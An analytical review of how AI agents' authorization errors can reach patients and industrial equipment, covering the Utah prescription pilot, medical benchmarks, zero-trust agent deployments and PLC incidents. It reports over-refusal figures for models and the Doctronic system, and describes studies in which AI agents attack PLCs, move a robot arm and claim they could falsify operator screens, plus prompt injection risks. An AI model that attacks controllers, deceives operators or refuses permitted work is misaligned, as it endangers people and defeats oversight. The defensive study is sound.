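Giving a judge the state helps only if the state is correct. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) reviews cases in which an autonomous system acts confidently on a false picture of the world. A sensor may drift, an object may block the view, or conditions may differ from those in the training data. A model may also wrongly infer that a surface or path is usable. The paper calls these failures silent because the software keeps running and reports no error.

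One definition of a silent physical-action failure is an action that the system authorizes even though it should have been refused in the true physical state, the evidence was too weak to support a decision, or both. Under this definition, a robot that drives through an aisle it has not properly observed has failed, even if the aisle turns out to be empty.

Or's main example is a warehouse robot that must be able to stop before it reaches an obstacle. The distance it needs is

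*d* = *vτ* + *v*² / (2*b*) + *m*

where *v* is the robot's speed, *τ* the delay before it starts to brake, *b* its braking deceleration and *m* a safety margin. At 1.2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.25 seconds, braking of 1.6 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.2 metres, the robot needs 0.30 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.95 metres. A blocked view has reduced the clearance that it can rely on to 0.8 metres, so the system should not authorize the movement.

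Without the margin, the robot would stop in 0.75 metres, just short of the obstacle. A collision is therefore not certain, but avoiding one depends on every number being accurate to within a few centimetres. Instead of refusing the trip, the system could authorize it at a lower speed. At 1 metre per second, the same calculation with the margin included gives about 0.76 metres. Or's scheme lets the system modify an action in this way, as well as authorize it, block it, switch to a fallback such as a safe stop, or refer it to a person.

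The robot might still proceed because each check relies on the one before it. Suppose its outdated map shows a clear aisle, so the planner proposes a shortcut. A filter for harmful instructions passes "move to the target pallet" because the text is harmless. The motor controller accepts the speed because it uses the same map. None of these checks tests whether the map is recent enough to rely on for the movement.

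One remedy is to authorize an action only if it satisfies the safety constraints in every state consistent with the evidence. If the sensors cannot distinguish a clear aisle from a blocked one, the system must assume that the aisle may be blocked. As in the light-curtain proof, a judge that cannot tell two states apart must give the same answer in both. This rule causes more wrongful refusals, because poor sensors leave more states possible and so rule out more actions.

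As the founder and chief executive of STATE16, a company in this field, Or has an interest in the review's conclusion that no existing line of research supplies a complete check between an AI model and physical action. He published the review under the company's name. The stopping-distance calculation does not depend on that conclusion, because it uses elementary mechanics and illustrative inputs.

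Hospitals face a similar problem with recorded observations. *Safety of Patient-Controlled Analgesia After Surgery in Children And Adolescents* reports that opioids depress breathing in about 2.3% of patients using patient-controlled pumps, which can lead to respiratory arrest. Nurses usually check for this periodically, but the visit rouses the patient, whose breathing briefly quickens. The nurse correctly records the faster rate, but it is misleading about the next hour. An agent that reads the record before approving another dose sees a normal value.

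A permitted command can also be unsafe because conditions change after the system checks them and before the equipment moves. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) separates the approval of a request from the command that follows, the attempt to execute it and the resulting physical change. Time can pass between any of these. Suppose a plant's software approves an agent's request to open an inlet valve while the tank is half full, but another pipe fills the tank while the command waits in a queue. The valve then opens on the basis of an outdated tank level. Taukoor and colleagues therefore want designers to ensure that changes between the check and the action cannot invalidate the decision.

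### Whether access management can be a safety system

Identity and access management (IAM) systems issue identities, authenticate them and determine what they may do. South argues that IAM becomes "a core safety and policy enforcement layer" when agents control physical systems. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, a post for the Cloud Security Alliance, goes further and describes authorization as the architecture "that prevents explosions". Kolhe leads product strategy for AI agents at Okta, which sells identity software, so he has a commercial interest in the claim.

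The claim is most persuasive when permissions set operating limits. Kolhe describes an agent that monitors chlorine and regulates pressure at a water treatment plant. If the agent inherits a general permission to manage water systems, an attacker who takes control of it could raise the chlorine to a toxic level. If its permission includes a maximum dose, the system refuses any higher dose, whether the agent has been hijacked, has made a mistake, or is following a careless instruction from an authorized user.

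Fixed limits also work when an agent acts too fast for a person to approve each action. South gives the example of an advertising agent that makes hundreds of changes in seconds. A person who had to approve each change would soon approve them without reading them, so South wants the service that receives the requests to enforce limits set in advance. A plant could enforce limits on setpoints in the same way.

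A permission with a fixed limit can be enough to stop commands that ask for a value outside the permitted range. The Singapore study, which included 35 such commands, offers some support for this. Mistral 7B denied eight of them when given only the text and 32 when also given the rules. Mistral Small 24B denied every command, including the 49 harmless ones, when given only the text. With the rules, it still denied all 35 unsafe commands but allowed 31 of the harmless ones. An access system that compares numbers in ordinary code should do better than either model.

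The safety of some commands depends on the state of the physical system. Kolhe's sample token has the same fields as the infusion token shown earlier, with the scope "actuator:write". It contains no level, pressure or position, so it is equally valid whether a tank is half full or about to overflow.

An access rule may be unable to enforce even a written limit. "Never exceed pressure Z" describes a result, but the agent's request may be only to open a valve. To apply the limit, the system has to know the current pressure and predict how opening the valve will change it. Some command gates attempt this by simulating the command first. "Keep the reservoir between X and Y" is even harder to enforce because the level can fall without any command, such as when a water main bursts. The access system then has no request to refuse, so preventing harm requires equipment that responds to the level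 itself.

Engineers must also show how reliably a safety function will work when a hazard arises. Kolhe gives no such evidence for an access system. A login service outage of a few minutes is a nuisance in an office, but it could be dangerous if the service were the only thing preventing an overpressure.

Access rules can take physical state into account. Attribute-based access control bases decisions on properties of the user, the target, the action and the environment. *RTS-ABAC* (2026) applies it to electrical substations, where a rule could use a live measurement as one of those properties. The paper reports a performance analysis and a laboratory demonstration. It also notes that the power sector still mostly uses role-based access, in which permissions follow from a person's job. Because a role is one property of a user, a utility could keep its roles and add conditions about the state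 of the equipment.

An access system can also reconsider a decision after making it. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, notes that an older model, usage control, already allowed access decisions to continue during use. His design ties an agent's authority to evidence that the agent can be trusted under present conditions, and reduces that authority when the evidence no longer applies. Each change in authority gets a new version number. The component that executes the agent's orders rejects any order queued under an earlier version and can require a fresh decision. Shajari has tested this only with simulated trading, where a late refusal has no physical consequences.

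An access system can read a pressure gauge before permitting a command, and AuthGuard-R already lets a signed mission depend on the robot's condition. But an access system that blocks a valve command because of a gauge reading is performing a safety function, and engineers should ask for the same evidence of reliability as for any other safety function. They would need to know how often the gauge is wrong, how old its reading may be, and what happens to the valve if the network fails.

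South is right that permissions belong in the safety case, because a well-chosen limit reduces the number of dangerous commands that reach the equipment. Kolhe's stronger wording would be justified only if the access system could also handle equipment faults and bad measurements. Taukoor and colleagues want plants to keep independent interlocks in the controller even when a separate component checks every command against the plant's state. The interlock also needs its own source of information. If it reads the same gauge as the access rule, a frozen display like the one at Buncefield can defeat both.

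## How authorization errors reach patients

In a hospital, pharmacists, nurses and other staff perform many of the checks that interlocks perform in an industrial plant. Whether an agent's error reaches a patient depends on which of these people still check its actions and whether they can see that something is wrong.

| Route | What a wrongful permission could change | Remaining checks | Who performs them |
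|---|---|---|---|
| Medication order | The drug, dose or patient | Review of the order, bedside barcode scan | Pharmacist, nurse |
| Prescription renewal | Whether a drug continues, and for how long | Review before or after dispensing, attention to side effects | Physician, pharmacist, patient |
| Dispensing | Which drugs a cabinet releases without prior review | Reading the label, barcode scan | Nurse |
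| Infusion | The rate, or the limits stored in the drug library | Order review, pump limits, bedside monitoring | Pharmacist, pump software, nurse |
| Insulin delivery | The glucose target or the dose settings | Pump limits, glucose alarms | Pump software, patient or family |
| Robotic procedure | The surgical plan or the patient file in use | Identity check before the first cut, view of the instruments | Surgical team |

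A pharmacist may notice a dose that is too high for a patient's kidneys, but a normal dose of a common drug looks unremarkable even when the agent has ordered it for the wrong patient. The barcode scan doesn't catch this error either, because it checks the vial and the wristband against the order, and both match.

Some permissions let an agent change a safeguard rather than a treatment. Suppose an agent that maintains a hospital's drug library raises the maximum rate for heparin. No patient's infusion changes that day, but if a nurse later types an extra zero, any pump that has downloaded the new library will accept the rate. An agent that can edit the list of drugs that a dispensing cabinet releases without pharmacist review could weaken a safeguard in a similar way. Neither change appears in any patient's chart, so the people who check orders have no reason to look for it.

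In most robotic surgery, a surgeon moves the instruments from a console, so an agent has little to command directly. An authorization error is more likely to reach the patient through the surgical plan. Some orthopaedic robots keep a saw inside a boundary that the surgeon has drawn on a scan of the patient's bone. If an agent attaches another patient's plan to the case, the robot will enforce the wrong boundary. The team should catch this when it confirms the patient's identity, or when the robot matches the plan to the exposed bone and finds a poor fit. The error would be harder to catch if the agent changed the right patient's plan by a few millimetres.

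### The Vanderbilt override

On 26 December 2017, a patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville was waiting for a scan. A physician had ordered the sedative midazolam by its brand name, Versed, and a pharmacist had verified the order. RaDonda Vaught, a nurse, went to get it from an automated dispensing cabinet, which normally releases only drugs that a pharmacist has approved for the patient.

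Inspectors from the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the federal agency that oversees Medicare hospitals, reconstructed what happened next. Vaught typed "VE" and found no match, because the cabinet listed the sedative under its generic name. She used the override, which opened access to drugs beyond the patient's approved list, and selected the first result, vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those needed to breathe. She injected it and left. Staff found the patient unresponsive up to half an hour later, and she died the next day.

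The override let Vaught remove a drug that nobody had ordered for this patient, so no pharmacist had reviewed it. The imaging area had no barcode scanner to compare the vial with the order. After the injection, nobody monitored the patient's breathing. The vial's cap carried a warning that the drug was a paralysing agent. The drug's form was another warning, because vecuronium is a powder that a nurse must mix with liquid, whereas midazolam comes as a liquid. In 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and the judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

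A bad permission only partly explains the error. Vaught was entitled to use the cabinet, and hospitals allow overrides because an emergency may not leave time for a pharmacist's review. The correct drug was in the cabinet under its generic name, so a search that recognised both brand and generic names could have prevented the error. A scanner in the imaging area could have caught it before the injection. Vaught argued that delays in the hospital's systems had made overrides routine, but a hospital medication-safety officer testified that staff had fixed the technical problems weeks earlier.

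An agent with the same override could make the same mistake by accepting the first result of a name search. It would not handle the vial, so it could not notice the cap or the powder. The nurse who received the drug could still notice them, but might assume that the system had already matched the drug to the order.

### Drafting, sign-off and acting alone

Clinical agents differ in how much they may do before a person intervenes. An agent that drafts a note or an order has no effect on treatment until a clinician adopts the text. With sign-off, the agent prepares a complete order and a clinician releases it by approving it. An agent that acts alone releases the order itself, and a clinician reviews it later or not at all. A hospital or regulator can move the same model between these arrangements by changing a rule, without changing the model's software.

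Software already controls some treatment without a person approving each dose. In automated insulin delivery, a controller adjusts a pump based on readings from a glucose sensor. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the iLet system's dosing software independently raises, lowers, maintains or suspends the background dose, and also commands correction and mealtime doses. Unlike agents that choose among tools, these dosing algorithms were reviewed by the FDA for this one task.

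UpDoc, a diabetes app that the FDA cleared on 23 December 2025, adds a language model to dosing software. The patient reports readings by voice or text and receives new insulin instructions. The law firm Steptoe explains that the model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose. McGuireWoods, another law firm, says the app carries out a treatment plan specified by a healthcare provider. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, a reading of the FDA summary by the consultancy Innolitics, adds that providers set the glucose targets and safety protocols.

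Under this design, a misled model may pass on a false glucose reading, but it cannot invent its own dosing rule. The provider's settings remain a sensitive target, because an agent with permission to edit them could change every later dose even while the algorithm worked correctly. The patient still gives the injection and may question an unusual dose.

The US Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) aims to give agents much more authority through its ADVOCATE programme, which funds agents for people with heart failure. ARPA-H wants these agents to adjust medications, appointments, diet and exercise autonomously, with a second AI system supervising them. It has chosen three teams, including UpDoc, to build the agents, and requires an application for FDA authorization within 24 months of the contract award. In UpDoc's proposed agent, a rules system built by clinicians must validate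 each action before the agent carries it out. Stanford University is building the supervising AI system.

The FDA is advising ADVOCATE but has not authorized its agents. Kaiser Permanente, a large health system, plans to start in shadow mode, where an agent's decisions do not affect care, and also to run randomized trials. ADVOCATE shows what agencies want agents to do, but it has not yet produced results on whether agents can adjust heart drugs safely.

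### Prescription renewal in Utah

Utah has gone further with a narrower task. On 6 January 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce announced a pilot in which an AI system renews prescriptions for chronic conditions (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). Doctronic, the company that built the system, may offer 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of drugs already prescribed by a licensed provider. The system is not allowed to start a treatment or change a dose.

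The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although titled a draft, it carries signatures from October 2025. A patient first proves their identity through an outside verification service, then photographs the pill bottle or its label. The software matches the name and reads the drug and dose. It then checks Surescripts, a prescription-records network, and refers the case to a physician if it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose or schedule. It then asks the patient about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in health, and decides whether to renew the prescription.

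Human review decreases in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | A monthly sample of 5–10% |

Pharmacists receive each renewal labeled as AI-generated and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. The label matters because the agreement allows a prescriber to be named without taking any other part in the renewal.

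The identity checks are strong, but they cannot establish that the patient still needs the drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) lists facts that may be missing from a dispensing record, including a new diagnosis of kidney disease, a recent pregnancy, and a physician's decision to stop a drug whose prescription remains active. In the last case, the right patient renews a genuine prescription and continues a treatment that a physician has ended. A pharmacist may catch some of these errors. A source quoted in Drug Topics (2026) said that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of a patient renewing lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, while Doctronic's system cannot.

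The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had begun, and asked the state in April to suspend it. The Board argued that a clinician must reassess the dose, side effects and interactions for every refill. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) declined because a physician was still reviewing every refill. This review addressed the immediate danger but not the Board's objection to the later phases.

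The two sides also disagree about what to compare the pilot with. The Office's memorandum points out that busy clinics often approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists may already dispense an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own records. It also cites an estimate linking missed medication to about 125,000 US deaths a year. These are good reasons to compare the pilot with ordinary care instead of ideal care. But the memorandum concedes that a patient's longer history matters most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot is for.

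The drug list has about 190 entries and excludes controlled substances and injectables. According to the memorandum, it also excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the same memorandum proposes requiring current laboratory values before releasing three drugs on the list that affect blood clotting. It also proposes removing flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. The Office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full health records, rather than require it, and that the company record the reasons patients give for refusing.

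Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. At least one of the two accepted the renewal in 97% of cases. Physicians considered the system overly cautious in 31% of the cases it would not renew.

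If those percentages held in phase 2 and 1,000 patients each made one request, the system would recommend about 720 renewals. In about 22 of them, neither physician would have approved the renewal on the information available, but the prescription would already have gone to the pharmacy. Another 87 or so patients would face an unnecessary referral. The 22 renewals would not necessarily cause injury, since a physician may only have wanted a recent test result, and a later review could still prompt a call to the patient. How soon that call must come to prevent harm depends on the drug. These estimates are uncertain because the sample was small and Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more cases, which would reduce unnecessary referrals but might increase the number of renewals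 that neither physician would have approved.

The pilot was still in phase 1 after seven months. In October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, described physician approval as still compulsory. Fierce Healthcare reports that only 10% of cases will be reviewed in phase 2, whereas the agreement requires retrospective review of all of them. This discrepancy is large enough that the state should resolve it before removing the requirement for prior approval.

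Utah announced three more pilots on 5 October. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes one from August AI that renews existing prescriptions, one from Expect Fitness that drafts pelvic-floor exercise plans, and one from Nolla Health that can issue a first prescription for a topical acne treatment. Two physicians will initially review every Nolla prescription. Before Nolla can move to retrospective review, its system's decisions must match the physicians' at least 95% of the time, and it must miss no case that should have been stopped or sent straight to a physician. Doctronic's agreement lists similar measures but sets no minimum score. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the state has also signed agreements with two large health systems to test more tools.

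### Agents on a simulated record system

MedAgentBench tests whether agents can work in an electronic health record. Physicians wrote its 300 tasks, which fall into ten categories and use about 785,000 records from 100 de-identified patients. An agent has up to eight rounds to finish a task. In each round it can read data, submit an entry such as an order, or end the task. A grader compares answers with a reference and checks orders against a set of rules.

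Ghafouri (2026) used the benchmark in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* to test models as reviewers of other agents' work. She first ran two agents with published weights on the original tasks and 15 extra medication tasks, twice each. The grader accepted 48% of gpt-oss 120B's runs and 45% of Qwen3 32B's. Both models date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what the strongest agents can do now. The scores also combine all ten categories, and a failure to retrieve a laboratory result counts the same as a wrong dose.

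Only three of the benchmark's original 300 tasks require a medication order, so Ghafouri added more. Of the 34 correct examples of medication orders she needed, 32 came from scripts because suitable agent runs were unavailable. The original grader can also miss dangerous omissions. When she deleted a required laboratory check from 38 correct runs but left the order in place, the grader accepted all 38.

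The simulated server acknowledges an order without saving it. An agent that orders potassium and then rereads the record will not find the order, so the test cannot show whether the agent would notice a duplicate. The simulation also has no pharmacist to question the dose and no patient whose potassium level changes. The benchmark can show that an agent submitted the wrong order, but not whether the order would have reached a patient.

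### A zero-trust deployment

Under the zero trust approach to security, a system checks every request, even those from inside its own network. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) applies this approach to nine agents at a healthcare technology company whose subsidiaries serve hospital networks. Maiti is an executive at Commure, a health technology company, and runs a security firm, so he has an interest in showing that such controls work.

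His threat model has six categories. Agents may expose credentials, misuse their ability to run commands, send data to outside destinations, follow injected instructions, or retrieve too many patient records from a database. The sixth is configuration drift, in which administrators secure one agent's machine and overlook another.

Four layers of control address these threats. A sandbox separates each agent from the machine that runs it. A proxy holds the passwords and keys, so the agent can use a service without seeing them. Network rules restrict each agent to an approved list of destinations. The last layer labels the source of each message and tells the model not to take instructions from untrusted text. Maiti considers this the weakest layer because it works only if the model complies.

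On 11 March 2026, an auditing agent scanned the fleet and reported four high-severity problems on three machines. One machine held 12 exposed credentials in a start-up file, and two had credential files that any user of the machine could read. The company fixed all four problems that day, while several medium-severity findings remained open. Six of the nine machines had nothing above low severity. The auditing agent is the most valuable target because it can log in to every machine in the fleet, and Maiti suggests that future designs separate scanning from repair.

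The paper describes a 90-day deployment, but its dated milestones cover only 3 February to 11 March. The deployment had not yet fully migrated to the complete four-layer system. Maiti matches the controls to eleven cases from an earlier red-team study and claims that they protect directly against nine, but he did not rerun the attacks. One of the eleven cases needed no defence because it involved agents helping each other solve a problem.

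The threat model maps each category to US health-privacy rules, and most of the controls protect data and credentials. They would do less to protect patients from an agent that can write orders. The network rules would have to allow requests to the hospital's record system, so they would also allow an order for ten times the intended dose, and the proxy would attach a valid credential to it. As with the infusion token, the record system or a separate check would have to limit which patients the agent can write orders for, and which drugs and doses it can order.

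### Reported injuries

As of October 2026, no one appears to have publicly attributed a patient injury to an AI agent's authorization error. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reports no serious safety incidents in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page covering roughly the first three months. An outside red team found potential vulnerabilities under adversarial use, but the Office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

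This is weak evidence that agents are safe. A physician approved every Utah renewal in that period, so the record cannot show what would have happened without one. Doctronic has to report only the harm it learns of, and a patient who becomes ill may go to an emergency department where staff don't know about the pilot. Even perfect reporting on all of phase 1 could not rule out a serious injury rate of around one in 100, because the sample is too small. If the true rate were *p* per patient, the chance of seeing no serious injuries among 250 patients would be (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰, which is still 5% when *p* is about 1.2%.

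An injury could also become public without anyone connecting it to an authorization error. If the log records the agent's order under a physician's name, investigators may attribute the injury to a prescribing mistake. The Vanderbilt death became public only in late 2018, after an anonymous complaint led to the federal inspection, even though the cabinet had recorded who took the drug and that she had used the override.

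## How authorization errors reach plants and machines

An agent that can write to a controller may still be unable to move the equipment. A programmable logic controller holds many values that the process never uses, and control logic and interlocks restrict the values that do drive equipment. A wrongly granted permission causes physical damage only if the agent's command gets past the logic and interlocks and its effect lasts long enough.

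### From a write to a physical effect

A PLC runs its program in a repeating cycle called a scan, often many times a second, and each scan sends new commands to the actuators. If an agent writes a value between two scans, the next scan may overwrite it. For example, if an agent writes "open" to a tank's inlet valve while the program's logic requires the valve to be closed, the next scan recalculates the valve's position and overwrites the agent's value.

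How long the wrong value lasts matters because most processes respond slowly. Suppose a tank with a capacity of 20 cubic metres is half full and gains 1 cubic metre a minute while its inlet valve is open, so its level rises by 5 percentage points a minute. If the program corrects the error after a tenth of a second, the valve has hardly begun to move. If the valve stays open for 30 seconds, the level reaches 52.5%. The tank would overflow after ten minutes, but an interlock that closes the valve at 90% would act after eight.

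A wrong command has a sustained physical effect only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The controller accepts the command. It may refuse if staff have switched the equipment to local control.
2. The command changes a value that the process uses, rather than, say, a maintenance counter.
3. The control program does not overwrite the new value.
4. No interlock or trip blocks the action, or reverses it before the process reaches a dangerous condition.
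5. The process has time to respond before an operator or another system corrects the error.

The time available to stop a harmful command varies widely. In 2021, someone changed a chemical setting at a water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida. CyOTE (2025), a US Department of Energy programme that studies attacks on industrial systems, reports that the plant had alarms for dangerous chemical levels. Officials said the change would have taken 24 to 36 hours to affect the water supply. Others have since disputed that an intruder was responsible, but the delay would have been the same if an employee had made the change by mistake. A robot arm, by contrast, can strike someone within a second of starting to move, so people working near it depend on interlocks that act before the movement begins.

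### The Maroochy sewage releases

In early 2000, pumps in the sewerage system of Maroochy Shire, in Queensland, Australia, stopped when they should have been running. Alarms failed to reach the central computer, and pumping stations lost contact with it. Abrams and Weiss, in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, trace the faults to Vitek Boden, who had been site supervisor for Hunter Watertech, the contractor that installed the control system. He resigned in December 1999, and the council then turned him down for a job. Between late February and 23 April, he drove around the area on at least 46 occasions, sending radio commands to the sewage equipment. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage spilled into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel, killing marine life.

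Boden could still command the pumps after his resignation ended his authority to do so. He had a control computer that should have been in Hunter Watertech's possession, along with the company's configuration software and a suitable radio. The stations accepted messages based on the station number they carried, which identified the sender but did not authenticate it. The council had no account to close, so to revoke his access it would have had to recover the equipment or change how the stations recognised a legitimate sender.

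The system had no cybersecurity defences, and its alarms failed as a safeguard because Boden could switch them off. On the last night he disabled them at four stations. The central computer could not control the stations properly, so technicians travelled to the affected ones and corrected the faults by hand. This limited the damage somewhat and probably prevented further overflows.

Staff took time to recognise that a person was responsible. They first blamed installation errors, but the settings kept changing after they reinstalled the software. A Hunter Watertech employee then recorded the radio traffic and found that the false messages carried the number of a station that was working properly. He gave the real station a new number, so any message using the old number had to be false. This worked until the intruder switched to another number. Police, who by then had Boden under surveillance,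 stopped his car on 23 April and found the equipment. The engineer in charge of the water and sewage systems later concluded that such systems must record every device access and command.

A jury convicted Boden of 27 computer offences, one count of causing serious environmental harm and two of stealing, according to Queensland Judgments, a database of court decisions. The judge sentenced him to two years in prison. In May 2002 the appeal court set aside six of the convictions but left the sentence in place, although Abrams and Weiss write that his appeal failed.

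An agent's operator could make the same mistake by cancelling the agent's account but leaving the machine it ran on connected to the controller. If the controller does not check who is sending messages, anything else on that machine can use the connection.

### The Triton incident

Boden reached computers that ran ordinary pumps. In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia reached its safety controllers, separate computers that shut the process down when it becomes dangerous. Investigators called the intruders' software Triton. Each controller had a key switch that controlled whether it accepted new programs, and staff had left the switch in the position that allowed programming.

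Engineers need that permission when they install or update a safety program. The authorization error was leaving it in force after the work was finished. The switch gave an intruder the same permission as an engineer, so its protection depended on someone turning the key back.

The known physical consequence was an unplanned shutdown. The controllers ran their program on redundant processors and checked them against each other. When a check failed, they brought the process to its safe state. This self-check worked even though the key switch had failed to block the intruders. If the intruders' changes had passed the check, the plant might have kept running without a working safety function, and the operators might not have found out until they needed it.

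*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists Triton among the attacks that showed how a compromised control or protection function can affect physical operations. Giving an agent permission to reprogram a safety controller is much more dangerous than letting it change a setpoint, because safety trips can still stop the process after a wrong setpoint, but a wrong safety program can remove the trips. An agent that edits a hospital's drug library has similar power over later infusions. Keeping safety controllers separate from the agent's network would reduce this risk, but the separation has to cover programming as well as everyday commands.

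### AI agents on real controllers

Boden had helped install the system he attacked. Zhou and colleagues tested whether AI agents without such inside knowledge could turn network access to a controller into a lasting physical effect. They connected four commercial PLCs to simulated processes involving tanks and heaters. Each agent received the controller's network address, a description of the process, limited live readings and a harmful condition to cause. The researchers withheld the controller's program, its communication protocol and the list of values that affected the process.

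Five language models were each run three times on all 16 combinations of controller and process, for a total of 240 runs. Fixed rules scored the runs from network, controller and process records, so an agent's own claim of success did not count.

| Stage reached | Runs out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Found the controller's service | 191 |
| Read valid data from it | 142 |
| Wrote a value that the controller accepted | 141 |
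| Changed a value that the process uses | 137 |
| Held a warning condition for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Held the full harmful condition for 30 seconds | 75 |

The agents held the harmful condition in 31% of runs, including at least one run on every combination of controller and process. Another 98 runs ended before the agent had read any valid data. Nearly all of those were on two of the controllers, and only GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash managed to read data from either. In a further 62 runs, the agent changed a value that the process used but failed to hold the harmful condition because the change was too weak, the control logic opposed it, or the effect was too brief.

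The models differed most in this later part of the task. GPT 5.5 changed a relevant value in 40 of its 48 runs and held the harmful condition in 38 of them. DeepSeek V4 Pro changed a relevant value in 23 runs and caused a brief disturbance in 20, but held the harmful condition in only five. Counting accepted writes would therefore have been a fair guide to what GPT 5.5's agent could do to the process, but would have greatly overstated what DeepSeek's could do.

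The controllers' own protection left gaps. In each process, the harmful condition could exist without triggering the programmed response:

| Process | Harmful condition | When the protection acts | Runs that held the condition, out of those that changed a relevant value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tank | Level above 85% | Level reaches 90% | 25 of 34 |
| Heated vessel | Temperature above 130°C | Temperature passes 135°C | 20 of 36 |
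| Heated tank | Level above 85% and temperature above 60°C | High level, but the response leaves the heater as it was | 19 of 34 |
| Four linked tanks | One tank above 85% while another stays between 45% and 60% | An upper tank passes 95% | 11 of 33 |

These results show why an engineer should check combinations of values as well as extremes. In the heated tank, for example, protection that responds only to a high level may leave the tank too hot. The results do not show how often real plants have such gaps, because the researchers chose both the harmful conditions and the protection.

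In one further test, all the processes ran on a software controller with a single common protocol. The agents changed a relevant value in all 60 runs and held the harmful condition in 30. An unfamiliar protocol had slowed or stopped the agents, but it gave no lasting protection. In another test, the researchers gave agents more detailed process readings. Among runs that changed a relevant value, the share that held the harmful condition rose from 44% to 64%.

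This second finding is awkward for plants that want to use agents legitimately. Zhou and colleagues recommend that access to detailed monitoring data should not automatically include permission to write. But an agent that adjusts a process needs both, and its owner will already have connected it to the plant and told it what each value means. An agent hijacked by prompt injection would therefore start past the stage at which 98 of the test runs ended. The owner can still limit which values the agent may change and by how much.

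The 31% figure does not estimate the risk to a working plant. Each run used a simulated process and one controller, which the researchers had deliberately left writable. No operator could intervene, and the study did not measure damage to equipment. A real tank that stood at 86% for 30 seconds might harm nobody. A real attacker would also have to reach the controller first, which the agents did not have to do.

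### The Booz Allen tests

On 6 October 2026, the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton published tests that included this earlier stage. Its isolated laboratory imitated a manufacturing plant, with office and production networks, real controllers, a supervisory system, a motor and a robot arm. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, the AI models met all eight of the company's attack objectives. One run went from breaching the outer network to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another test, a model found the robot arm and moved it.

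The models had to stop for human approval before they exploited a vulnerability or took an action with a physical effect. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), a Greek news report, adds that Booz Allen used two models from leading providers and declined to name them. The approvals kept the tests under control, but they are weak evidence of how well human review works as a defence, because the people giving approval wanted to see what the models could do, whereas a plant operator would have strong reasons to refuse.

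Firewalls, network separation and security software on individual computers delayed some actions and blocked others. One controller initially rejected a stop command, and in one run a local-control setting prevented a motor from being started remotely. But the models often found another way. Help Net Security reports that they mostly relied on default passwords and the devices' own protocols. Many industrial devices accept a correctly formed command without authenticating the sender, so an intruder who can reach them has few protections left to bypass.

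One supervisory gateway already had authenticated connections to 14 devices, including every PLC the model had identified. Anyone who controlled the gateway could use its authority over all 14, a form of the confused deputy problem, because each device would be receiving a valid connection from a trusted machine. If a plant gave a legitimate agent access to such a gateway, the agent's mistakes could affect every connected device unless the gateway limited what the agent could send.

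The model's output also stated that it could send commands to the controllers while making the operators' screens show something else. Operators who relied on those screens might not correct a fault in time. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion article, points out that the model inferred this capability, and that the test did not show false measurements deceiving an operator. The article also notes that Booz Allen chose the objectives and the environment, and that nobody has independently replicated the results. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services, so it has a commercial interest in the threat. The tests are good evidence that current models can complete such attacks in a laboratory, but they do not give a success rate for real plants.

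There is less evidence of AI reaching industrial controllers outside the laboratory. According to Help Net Security, the industrial security company Dragos reported in May that an attacker had used commercial AI to map the networks of several Mexican government organizations. The AI identified a management interface in the water sector as a possible way into control systems, but Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached them. Over the past six months, other attackers have caused pressure loss and flooding at water utilities in at least seven US states and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. No one has publicly attributed those incidents to AI.

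### Legitimate agents and their checks

Companies and researchers are also building agents to control equipment. In the spray-coating system mentioned earlier, which Taukoor and colleagues attribute to Hofmann and colleagues, the language model writes values through OPC UA, a common industrial communication protocol. With no safety check between the model and the controller, any interlocks in the machine are the only automatic protection against a value that is valid in form but wrong for the machine's current state. Interlocks cover only the hazards that the machine's designers anticipated.

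Electricity grids present a similar problem on a larger scale. Opening one power line shifts its load onto others, which may then overload, and it can also cut part of the network off from the rest. The command can be correctly formed and come from an authorized agent in either case. Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, calls an agent's failure to foresee such consequences "action blindness". He proposes simulating each command before release, and compares five earlier language-model systems for grid work:

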